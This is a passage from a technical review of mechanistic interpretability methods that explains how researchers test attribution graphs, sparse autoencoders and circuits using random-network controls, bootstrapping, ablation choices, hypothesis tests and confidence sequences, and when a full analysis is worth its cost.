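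Fixing the attention weights also limits what the graphs can explain. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the output, but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not the main thing to explain, and report many other cases in which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

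Where the method applies, its predictions are informative but imperfect. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew substantially over further layers.

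Most of the computation goes into training the cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with two million features for Gemma-2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100, and one with five million features for Gemma-2 9B about 3,844 hours. After training, each new graph mainly requires backward passes through the model, so the method makes more sense for studying many behaviours than for a single one.

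### Why a missing mechanism may still be present

A transcoder is trained to match the MLPs' outputs with few active features, but not to compute them through the same steps. The original model can therefore contain a mechanism that the replacement model lacks.

Ameisen and colleagues use the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark", as an example. With a separate transcoder for each layer, features for Copenhagen activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder merges the repeated steps into features in the first layer, so this interaction disappears from the graph. If the original model does have this interaction, the simpler graph is easier to read but shows the wrong mechanism.

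Graphs can also miss mechanisms that work by keeping a feature inactive. In Haiku, features for known people and answerable questions suppress "can't answer" features. An attribution graph shows only active features by default, so a researcher has to know to add the suppressed ones. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

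A mechanism that appears in a graph is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers can test by changing the same features in the original model. A mechanism's absence from the graph is much weaker evidence, especially if the graph has many error terms or the behaviour depends on attention. A researcher who suspects a particular mechanism should look for it directly in the original model.

Feature labels need testing too. Even for addition, where Ameisen and colleagues could check every pair of two-digit numbers, they had made numerous mistakes when labelling features from example texts. They had thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

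### Do reconstruction and sparsity predict usefulness?

Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructs activations with a given number of active features. This measure can be misleading because an autoencoder with unlimited features could assign a separate one to every activation it sees. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active feature, but it would be a lookup table that explains nothing.

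Feature absorption is a more realistic problem. One feature might represent mammals and another pigs, with both active in a text about pigs. If the pig feature also includes the mammal direction, the mammal feature can stay inactive for pigs. The reconstruction is just as good with one fewer active feature, but the mammal feature now means "mammals except pigs". A circuit that includes this feature will seem to have an arbitrary exception.

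Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested over 200 autoencoders on eight metrics. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn features at several levels of generality, were slightly worse than some other designs on the usual trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. But at typical sparsity levels they did best on five metrics:

- absorption;
- sparse probing, which tests whether a few features can identify a concept;
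- RAVEL, which tests whether features can change one fact without changing related ones (such as the country Paris is in, but not its language);
- spurious correlation removal (SCR), which tests whether ablating a few features removes a classifier's bias;
- targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which tests whether ablating the features for one class leaves classifiers for other classes unharmed.

Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved reconstruction but worsened absorption, although absorption worsened only slightly for the Matryoshka design. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that a good trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity is necessary but not sufficient.

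Some of the metrics behind this conclusion have problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. Chanin could then compare each autoencoder's benchmark scores with how closely its features matched the true ones. The table shows the rank correlations between the two when each test used a small or large number of features.

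| Test | Small number | Correlation | Large number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.55 | 16 | 0.82 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | 500 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 500 | −0.64 |

With 500 features, better autoencoders tended to get worse SCR scores. Even with ten features, a perfect autoencoder built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. On a real model, both SCR and TPP scores with 500 features fell during training, as if training made the autoencoders worse. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

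This weakens two of the five results in favour of Matryoshka autoencoders, although Karvonen and colleagues mainly ablated 20 features, which falls between the settings in the table. The sparse probing result is also uncertain, because scores fell within a narrow range and Chanin found the original version of the test noisy when it used a single feature. RAVEL's overall score was much more repeatable, but Chanin couldn't check it against known features, and the audit didn't cover absorption. The broad conclusion still holds, because the lookup-table argument and absorption show how reconstruction and sparsity can improve without producing better features.

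Small differences between autoencoders are harder to measure. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants three times each, and only seven of 34 metrics clearly distinguished differences between the variants from random variation. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. The others were RAVEL's overall score and two versions of sae-probes, a sparse probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of five. On several other metrics, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

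An ordinary linear classifier may be a better choice than an autoencoder if the researcher already knows what to look for. Chanin cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which such classifiers detected concepts better than classifiers built on autoencoder features, even when labels were scarce or noisy. Autoencoders and transcoders are useful as proxies mainly because they can suggest features nobody had thought of.

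### Overlap with a known circuit

Researchers often compare a new circuit with one found earlier by hand. Once the known circuit exists, counting the components they share takes almost no computation. But this count weights every component equally, even though a single missing one can stop a circuit from working.

The most extreme example of high overlap with low faithfulness is an IOI circuit in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, which had at least 90% of the manual circuit's components but 0% faithfulness. The equivalent circuit for completing a range of years reached 51%. On subject–verb agreement, an EAP circuit with about 250 edges overlapped more with the exact-patching circuit than an EAP-IG circuit did, but the EAP circuit was unfaithful while the other two worked well.

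The paper also tests whether overlap predicts how well a circuit for one task works on another. Across all pairs of tasks, the correlation between component overlap and faithfulness was 0.86. However, much of this came from easy cases, in which circuits shared almost nothing or nearly everything. In the middle of the range, overlap was much less informative:

| Circuit from | Tested on | Component overlap | Faithfulness |
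|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") | Naming a capital's country | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Naming a capital's country | Naming a category | 0.58 | 0.20 |

Overlap is the same in both directions, but faithfulness isn't, partly because the circuit for categories is much larger. Measuring what share of one circuit the other contains accounts for a difference in size, but it exaggerated the similarity of other pairs. High overlap is a good reason to test a circuit's faithfulness, but it can't replace the test. Low overlap doesn't prove that a circuit is wrong, since a model may have several circuits for the same task.

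Comparing the scores of all the edges, instead of only those in the final circuits, can still point to differences worth investigating. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) did this for addition in Gemma-2 2B, with one to eight digits in each number. The 64 combinations of lengths fell into about five groups, each with similar edge rankings. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number, even though the order doesn't affect the sum. Reversing the lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

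The number of groups depends on the cut-off, and a lower cut-off put all 64 combinations in one group. Measuring accuracy directly is also a quicker way to find problems that the model gets wrong. The edge scores are more useful as a guide to where the model may use different methods.

### Small models as previews

Experiments on a small model take less computation, and its circuits usually have fewer parts to explain. However, a larger model may not use the same mechanism.

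Marks and colleagues compared how Pythia-70M and Gemma-2 2B choose between "has" and "have" after phrases like "The girl that the teacher sees", where the nearest noun isn't the subject. Gemma is more than 25 times larger and comes from a different developer. Both circuits had features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb. Both also had a second route, in which features that detect the end of the clause carry this information to the verb. Only Gemma's circuit had features that keep track of a noun's number until the end of its phrase.

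This suggests a small model can reveal part of a larger model's mechanism. But Marks and colleagues kept the circuits small enough to label by hand, with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma. Each circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the models could differ greatly in the computation these circuits leave out.

Some broader evidence supports using small models. Ameisen and colleagues cite a study by Tigges and colleagues, which found that many circuit analyses were consistent across model sizes and stages of training. A researcher can use a circuit from a small model to decide which components to patch in a larger one. But if the small model lacks a mechanism, the larger one may still have it, because larger models can do things that smaller ones can't.

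Results about methods don't always carry over between model sizes either. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* repeated its comparison in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, with 100 examples per task. EAP-IG again beat EAP wherever they clearly differed, but the complete failure on subject–verb agreement seemed to disappear. The larger models' results don't cover the smallest circuits. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka autoencoders lost their advantage on SCR in Pythia-160M. They suggest that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less robustly, though Chanin's results raise the possibility that SCR itself is part of the problem.

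### Signals during training

Researchers can use saved checkpoints to compare a model before and after it acquires an ability. A sudden drop in the loss or a rise in accuracy on a task can show which checkpoints to compare. Loss and accuracy are easy to record, but gradual changes inside the network may not visibly affect them.

The local learning coefficient is a more elaborate signal. It measures how quickly the range of parameter settings that work almost as well as the current ones shrinks as the definition of "almost" becomes stricter. If ε is the allowed increase in loss, the volume of acceptable settings is roughly proportional to

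ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient. In a model with one parameter, w, and a loss of w², the acceptable values lie within √ε of zero, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, they lie within the fourth root of ε, and λ is 1/4. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 makes the acceptable range ten times smaller in the first model, but only about three times smaller in the second.

Parameters that have no effect on the loss don't add to λ. With two parameters, λ is 1 if the loss is w₁² + w₂², but 1/2 if the loss is just w₁². The coefficient therefore indicates how tightly the loss constrains the parameters. A new mechanism that needs precise parameter values could raise it.

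Large networks have too many parameters for anyone to calculate this volume directly, so researchers estimate λ by sampling parameter values near each checkpoint. This takes more computation than recording the loss, but it doesn't require a hypothesis about a particular circuit.

A change in λ can help a researcher choose which checkpoints to compare, but it doesn't show what changed in the network. The coefficient is a single number for the whole network, so two mechanisms that form together produce one combined change. If another part becomes simpler at the same time, the total may not change. To show that a rise in λ marks the formation of a particular circuit, the researcher has to test that circuit by patching or ablation at checkpoints before and after the rise.

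## What tests should a proxy result pass before it is believed?

A proxy measure can give a convincing result for reasons unrelated to the mechanism. A network that has learned nothing might get the same score, or the score might depend on an unusual sample of prompts or one particular way of ablating components. The easiest tests for these errors only repeat the proxy measure under different conditions, while the others require new interventions on the model.

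### Random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. A scan measures so many places that some will match any pattern by chance, and the analysis didn't correct for this.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues tested the language model BERT after replacing all its weights with random numbers. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions in which the activations varied correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the review's sentiment better than chance. Random layers still respond differently to different words, so a probe can pick up on words like "awful"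 even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

The remedy is to compare a result with random networks instead of with guessing:

1. Choose a number that measures how good the result is, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Make several random versions of the network with the same architecture.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on each one, including any step that selects the best layer or component.
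4. Count the random versions that do at least as well as the real network, add 1, and divide by the number of random versions plus 1. This gives the p-value.

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one of the 20 does as well as the real network, the p-value rises to 0.095. A researcher who tests 12 layers separately and divides the threshold by 12 to correct for this needs at least 239 random networks.

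Méloux and colleagues used 20 random networks to recheck three kinds of probe. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, and the trained model was clearly better than the random ones by the final layers. The sentiment probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence that training produced a sentiment feature. BERT may still store something about sentiment, since 20 networks and 1,000 sentences may be too few to detect a difference.

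The right control depends on the claim. For the test on places, the researchers kept the trained model's word embeddings (its initial activations for each word) and randomised only the later layers. This shows whether training the later layers adds anything to what the embeddings already contain. Randomising the embeddings as well shows whether training mattered at all. Another common control, shuffling the labels while leaving the network unchanged, can show that a probe has found a real link between activations and labels, but a random network may have such a link too.

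Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on ordinary and randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether marked words in new examples activated the feature. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but random networks scored lower in the smaller models.

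The scores fell to about chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each word's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so that the same word no longer had a consistent representation. Text with consistent embeddings therefore seems to be enough to produce easily described features, even without learned computation.

The scale of the random weights also matters. Random networks whose weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the model at initialization did. A control with much smaller or larger weights could therefore make a method look better than it is.

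Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated the trained networks from the random ones, the entropy of each feature's activity over different tokens. This entropy is 0 bits if the feature responds to a single token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. It rose from layer to layer in the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones, which suggests that the random networks' features mostly detected particular words. A good description score should therefore count as evidence of a learned concept only if a measure like this supports it.

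### New samples and settings

A gradient score is usually an average over prompts, so a different sample of prompts gives a different score. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much scores vary from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean with exact patching, but often larger than the mean with EAP, the simplest gradient method for edges.

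Averaging over 100 prompts makes this variation ten times smaller, but edges near the cut-off can still swap ranks. Suppose two edges have true average scores of 0.10 and 0.11, each with a standard deviation equal to its mean. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge will have the higher 100-prompt average about a quarter of the time.

Bootstrapping measures how much the circuit depends on the choice of prompts. The researcher draws a new dataset from the original prompts with replacement and repeats the search. After 100 repetitions, the researcher calculates the average overlap between pairs of circuits (shared edges divided by edges in either circuit). If the program saves each prompt's scores, it can recompute the averages for each new dataset without running the model again.

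Méloux and colleagues did this for EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement and completing a range of years. They also tried new and paraphrased prompts. In the table, circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| What changed | Average overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
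| New prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two 100-edge circuits with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72 edges. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the circuits are more sensitive to sampling noise than to changes in the prompts themselves. But a new set of prompts also brings its own sampling noise, so the rows must differ in some other way too. For example, paraphrasing didn't cover subject–verb agreement.

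One paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under bootstrapping is above 0.8, which means that two circuits of 100 edges each must share at least 89. The average in the paper's own experiments is well below 0.8.

Changing the settings had larger effects. The table shows five circuits for completing a range of years in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The numbers of shared edges were calculated from the overlaps in the paper.

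| Method | How scores are combined | Replacement values | Edges | Shared with the 28-edge circuit | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Sum | Averages | 28 | 28 | 19% |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Sum | Another prompt | 16 | 16 | 20% |
| EAP | Sum | Another prompt | 23 | 15 | 20% |
| EAP-IG (activations) | Sum | Another prompt | 17 | 4 | 20% |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Median | Another prompt | 10 | 3 | 20% |

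The error rates are almost identical, so they can't be used to decide which edges are right. The 16-edge circuit lies entirely inside the largest one, but the last two have little in common with it. The overlaps were also low for IOI, but those circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the main problem there is that the search failed, not that it found several good answers.

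A researcher whose circuit fails this test shouldn't claim that any particular edge belongs to the mechanism. The circuits from repeated searches may still work equally well, as Makou and colleagues found for their copying task. They suggest keeping only the edges that most of the searches select.

However, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), which introduces CircuitKIT, describes EAP and EAP-IG circuits as highly stable when the data is resampled. CircuitKIT scores whole components or neurons instead of edges, which might explain why its circuits were more stable than those in other studies. Li and Subramani also found that the same heads and MLP blocks kept recurring. Researchers should therefore test stability for the type of component they plan to report.

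A stable score can still be inaccurate. If an attention head is saturated on every prompt, its gradient score will be too low every time, and resampling won't reveal the error. Detecting it requires an exact patch or, in some cases, a reliability score.

### Other ablations

Faithfulness scores also depend on how the researcher ablates the rest of the network. Miller and colleagues list six choices, including whether to ablate components or edges, which replacement values to use, and whether to ablate every token position. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices.

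The hand-made IOI circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference when measured with its discoverers' method. Miller and colleagues tried other reasonable methods and got scores above 100% and below 0%. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score, while replacing activations with values from another prompt instead of averages lowered it. Ablating specific edges at specific token positions, the setting that best matched the proposed circuit, typically gave a score well over 100%.

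The score also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the model has a logit difference of 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit has a logit difference of 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.5 for the model, so the score is 80%. Dividing first gives scores of 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. The 87% figure comes from averaging first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by dividing first. Some single prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide many prompts on which the circuit doesn't match the model.

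These differences don't necessarily mean that the circuit is wrong, because different ablations test different claims. Miller and colleagues recommend zeros for researchers who want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, since zeros also delete what all the prompts have in common. They recommend averages for researchers who only want to know how the model chooses between names.

Researchers should choose the ablation before they see the scores, then check whether their conclusion holds under the other ablations that suit the same question. This is especially important when they compare search methods, because Seth and colleagues warn that changing the ablation can reverse the methods' ranking.

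### Networks with a known circuit

Researchers can test a search method on a network whose circuit they already know. Tracr produces such networks by compiling a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so the programmer knows what each part does. Researchers can't run the same check on a circuit found in GPT-2, because nobody knows the right answer.

One of these networks computes the share of tokens so far in a sequence that are the letter x. It has two layers with one attention head each, but it doesn't use the first head or the second MLP. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two other search methods on this network, and none fully recovered the circuit.

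Miller and colleagues traced the problem to the answer key. One edge carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Setting the edge to zero deletes the positions and breaks the network, so the answer key included it. But the search methods replaced activations with values from other inputs, which left the positions unchanged, so the edge appeared to have no effect. When Miller and colleagues removed such edges from the answer key and made all three methods work on edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

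Even when the program is known, the right circuit depends on the ablation. If a search method fails on a compiled network, the researcher should check that the search and the answer key use the same ablation before concluding that the method is faulty.

Success on compiled networks doesn't carry over well to ordinary models. ACDC, for example, found only nine of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit. Compiled networks are tiny, and their unused parts do nothing. A trained model can have backup heads, parts that make the right answer less likely, and many components with small effects, all of which make its circuits harder to find.

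InterpBench tries to narrow this gap with transformers trained to contain a given circuit, so that their weights are more like those of an ordinary model. The small transformers that Makou and colleagues trained to follow two different rules served a similar purpose. But in both cases the researchers chose the mechanism in advance, and it may be much simpler than those a language model learns from ordinary text.

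### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A random network can't do the IOI task, so there is no behaviour for its circuits to reproduce. For a finished circuit, a more useful comparison is with the full model or with random circuits from the same model. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, use both in three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** The circuit should do better than the full model about as often as it does worse. It fails if the share of prompts on which it does better is significantly outside the range from 40% to 60%.
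- **Independence:** With the circuit ablated, the rest of the model should know nothing about the task. The researcher compares its scores on each prompt with the full model's, then shuffles one set of scores many times. The circuit fails if the real scores are more closely related than nearly all the shuffled ones.
- **Minimality:** Every edge should matter. To find out how much a useless edge affects the score, the researcher adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of its edges and repeats this thousands of times. An edge in the circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it doesn't have a larger effect than removing most of the random ones.

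They applied these tests to two Tracr networks and four circuits that other researchers had found in trained transformers. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. Both come from very small transformers. The other two, the IOI circuit and the circuit that completes a range of years, come from GPT-2 small.

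| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the full model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | None (always equal) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Range of years | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring result is unclear. The paper's main results list the circuit as minimal, but its appendix reports that fewer than half of the edges mattered significantly more than random ones.

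A circuit that fails the equivalence test has usually left out something that helps the model. The test doesn't measure the size of the difference, so a circuit that is very slightly worse on every prompt also fails. If a circuit fails the independence test, the rest of the model still contains information about the task, perhaps in backup components. A circuit that fails the minimality test contains unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges from the circuit for ranges of years, and about 20% from the IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

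A pass is harder to interpret in the equivalence and independence tests. Both tests assume at the start that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit can pass because there was too little data to show otherwise. The induction circuit passed the independence test on a dataset of 40 text sequences, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass. But with enough data, almost any real circuit would fail the independence test, because the test doesn't allow for even a small amount of leftover dependence.

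A less strict version compares the circuit with random circuits of different sizes. The circuits for IOI and ranges of years were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the edges. A circuit can therefore have some value even if it fails the strict tests.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing random edges. All four circuits passed when the random edges came from the rest of the model. But for IOI and ranges of years, patching the entire model did less damage than patching the circuit alone. This is odd because the circuit is only part of the model, and the effect disappeared when they set activations to zero instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

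### Confidence sequences

Researchers often check a faithfulness score while an experiment is running and stop once it looks good enough, which makes an ordinary confidence interval misleading. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true average only if the researcher chose the number of prompts in advance. Each extra check adds another chance for an interval to miss it.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each prompt, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average. The researcher can therefore stop testing after any prompt. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies confidence sequences to interventions on neural networks.

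The first step is to define what the average covers. The researcher specifies the set of prompts, how to choose the interventions, and a score between 0 and 1. The simplest type of sequence then divides the 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points, with most of it going to the early ones. After n prompts, the interval extends this far on either side of the measured average:

√(ln(2/δₙ) ÷ 2n), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 ÷ (π²n²)

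The values of δₙ over all n sum to 0.05. The table compares the resulting interval with an ordinary one, which uses the same formula with δₙ = 0.05.

| Prompts | Sample size fixed in advance | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.14 | ±0.26 |
| 500 | ±0.06 | ±0.13 |
| 2,000 | ±0.03 | ±0.07 |

The sequence is about twice as wide because it allows for repeated checking. Its width also doesn't depend on how much the scores vary, so it is just as wide when every prompt gives almost the same result.

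A second type of sequence uses imaginary bets to take advantage of consistent scores. Suppose a researcher wants to show that the average is above 0.90. A gambler starts with $1 and bets before each prompt that the score will be higher than 0.90. After the prompt, the gambler's money changes by a factor of

1 + bet × (score − 0.90)

If the true average is 0.90 or less, the gambler has no advantage, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching $20 therefore rules out an average of 0.90 or less with 95% confidence.

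With a bet of 0.5 and a score of 0.97 on every prompt, the money grows by 3.5% per prompt and reaches $20 after 88 prompts. Ruling out an average of 0.95 takes 302 prompts because the money grows by only 1% per prompt. In practice, the program adjusts the bet as results come in, but always sets it before reading the next score.

Asiaee tested five IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, ranging from 3 to 13 attention heads. For each circuit, Asiaee ran the model on the contrasting prompt, copied in the circuit's activations from the clean prompt, and measured how much of the original logit difference returned. The table shows how many samples it took to certify that the average recovery was at least 90% or 95%.

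| Heads | Average recovery | 90%, simple sequence | 90%, betting | 95%, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.4% | Over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 95.9% | Over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 97.0% | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 97.1% | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 97.2% | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

Betting makes certification practical, but the result is easy to overstate. The three-head circuit consists of name movers, which write the answer near the end of the model. Copying their activations from the clean prompt also copies the output of earlier heads that determines which name they write. Miller and colleagues point out that this kind of patching lets information from the clean prompt travel through edges outside the circuit. The 96% recovery therefore doesn't mean that the three heads can do the task alone, and it isn't comparable with the 87% for the 26-head circuit.

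The score also has to stay between 0 and 1, so Asiaee counts any recovery above 100% as 100%. A circuit that recovers 50% on half the prompts and 150% on the rest would score 75%. If it recovered 100% on the first half instead, it would score 100% despite overshooting on the rest.

A test's result can depend more on the choice of interventions than on the circuit. In another experiment, Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. The test replaced some of the remaining neurons' activations with values from another image, then checked whether the full and simplified networks still gave the same answer. The same two networks agreed 99% of the time when each activation had a 10% chance of being replaced, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

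A researcher may also want to run more tests on interventions that are likely to expose a failure. This biases the average, but weighting the results can correct it. If the experiment tests one kind of intervention three times as often as planned, each result of that kind counts a third as much. In Asiaee's comparison, however, ordinary random sampling required the lowest median number of tests, both to certify a good simplification and to rule out a bad one.

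Choosing the best of many candidates needs a further correction. A researcher who tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small can divide the 5% chance of error among them, so the gambler has to reach $2,880 instead of $20. Because the money grows exponentially, this takes only 232 prompts instead of 88 in the earlier example.

A confidence sequence concerns only the average over randomly chosen tests, so it allows for rare failures. The proofs of Hadad and colleagues are stronger in this respect because they cover every input in a small region. A confidence sequence also can't show that the metric captures the mechanism or that no other circuit would pass. Asiaee describes this as the difference between estimating a quantity and identifying the right causal structure. For example, all 85 perfect XOR circuits would pass a test of their answers, however many prompts the researcher used.

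### Which test detects which error

| Test | What it takes | Error it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Random networks | Repeating the analysis on 20 or more random networks | A signal that doesn't depend on training |
| Resampled prompts | Repeating the search on about 100 resampled datasets | Components that scored highly by chance |
| Other settings and ablations | A few more searches and faithfulness tests | A result that depends on one choice of method |
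| Known circuits | Running the search on small networks built or trained for the purpose | A search method that fails even when the answer is known |
| Equivalence | Running the circuit and the full model on each prompt | A circuit that usually does worse, or better, than the model |
| Independence | Running the model without the circuit | Information about the task outside the circuit |
| Minimality | Removing each edge, and thousands of random ones | Superfluous edges |
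| Confidence sequence | About 100 to 2,000 interventions in the IOI experiments | An average that looks good because of a small sample or a convenient stopping point |

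## When is a full mechanistic analysis worth its cost?

A proxy result can pass every test in the previous section and still not justify a full mechanistic analysis, because the analysis might fail or might tell researchers nothing they can use. A simple rule is to go ahead only if

chance of success × value beyond the proxy > cost

The chance of success is the probability of reaching a correct explanation, given the proxy result. The value is what that explanation adds to what researchers could do with the proxy alone. The cost covers staff time and computation.

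The value of a full mechanistic analysis depends on whether the explanation could change a decision. If a company will release its model whatever the analysis finds, even a perfect explanation adds little. The decision can also be scientific, such as which experiment to run next.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company's customer-service model sometimes approves refunds that it should refuse. The company could retrain the model on more examples, or first find out why the model makes the mistake. A gradient screen has identified a small group of attention heads that may be responsible.

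Out of 100 behaviours like this one, 20 have a mechanism that the company's researchers could explain. The screen flags as promising 80% of those 20 and 25% of the other 80, which is 16 behaviours that the researchers could explain and 20 that they couldn't. The chance that they could explain a flagged behaviour is therefore 16 in 36, or 44%.

The full analysis takes 15 working days. A correct explanation has a 40% chance of leading the company to a better fix, which would save 100 days of work, so a correct explanation would save 40 days on average. Multiplying this by the chance that the analysis succeeds gives an expected saving of 17.8 days, slightly more than the 15 days the analysis takes.

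The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Chance of success | Value | Expected benefit | Worth 15 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 44% | 40 days | 17.8 days | Yes |
| No screen | 20% | 40 days | 8.0 days | No |
| Only 5 in 100 behaviours have an explainable mechanism | 14% | 40 days | 5.8 days | No |
| False alarms on 50% of the other behaviours | 29% | 40 days | 11.4 days | No |
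| False alarms on 10% of the other behaviours | 67% | 40 days | 26.7 days | Yes |
| 10% chance of leading to a better fix | 44% | 10 days | 4.4 days | No |

The screen has the same error rates in the first and third rows, but a promising result is much weaker evidence of an explainable mechanism when such mechanisms are rare. In the last row, the proxy is as good as before and the analysis is just as likely to succeed, but the analysis isn't worth doing because the company would probably choose the same fix without it.

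The researchers could also run a short causal test before starting the full analysis. Suppose the test takes two days, and 90% of the explainable behaviours and 20% of the others pass. About half of the flagged behaviours would then go on to a full analysis, and each analysis would have a 78% chance of success. The average net gain per flagged behaviour would rise from 2.8 days to 6.3, even though the test rejects a few explainable behaviours.

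Under the rule, a failed analysis has zero value, but it can do harm if it produces a convincing wrong explanation. If one failure in ten does this, and acting on the explanation sets the company back 50 days, the expected loss is 2.8 days. That cancels the net gain from going straight to the full analysis.

### How often does an analysis succeed?

Published analyses are a poor guide to the chance of success, because researchers tend to choose simple tasks and publish the analyses that worked. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. Khadka ran ACDC on ten behaviours in GPT-2 small, looking for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9, and found one for nine of them. The exception was naming a country's capital, where the best circuit reached only 0.72. It was also the only behaviour of the ten for which no earlier work had published a small circuit.

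Khadka left out induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence. In GPT-2 small, the search could find a faithful induction circuit only when it started from about 16,000 candidate edges, half of the whole graph. The success rate of nine in ten therefore applies mainly to behaviours that someone had already analysed. It also covers only finding a faithful circuit, and a full analysis must still explain that circuit.

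### What takes the time

Finding a candidate circuit is now quick. Seth and colleagues timed six search methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Including two faithfulness tests, five methods took between 25 seconds and two and a half minutes, and ACDC took 55 minutes. A search over individual neurons and attention channels in Llama-3.2-1B also took about two and a half minutes.

However, that search kept 825,754 of the model's 1.2 million units because the researchers had set it to remove 30%, and nobody could explain a circuit of that size by hand. The fastest method on the IOI task found a circuit that was faithful in both tests, but 12 of its top 15 components were whole MLP blocks and none were heads from the known circuit. A researcher would still have to do most of the work of explaining what the method found.

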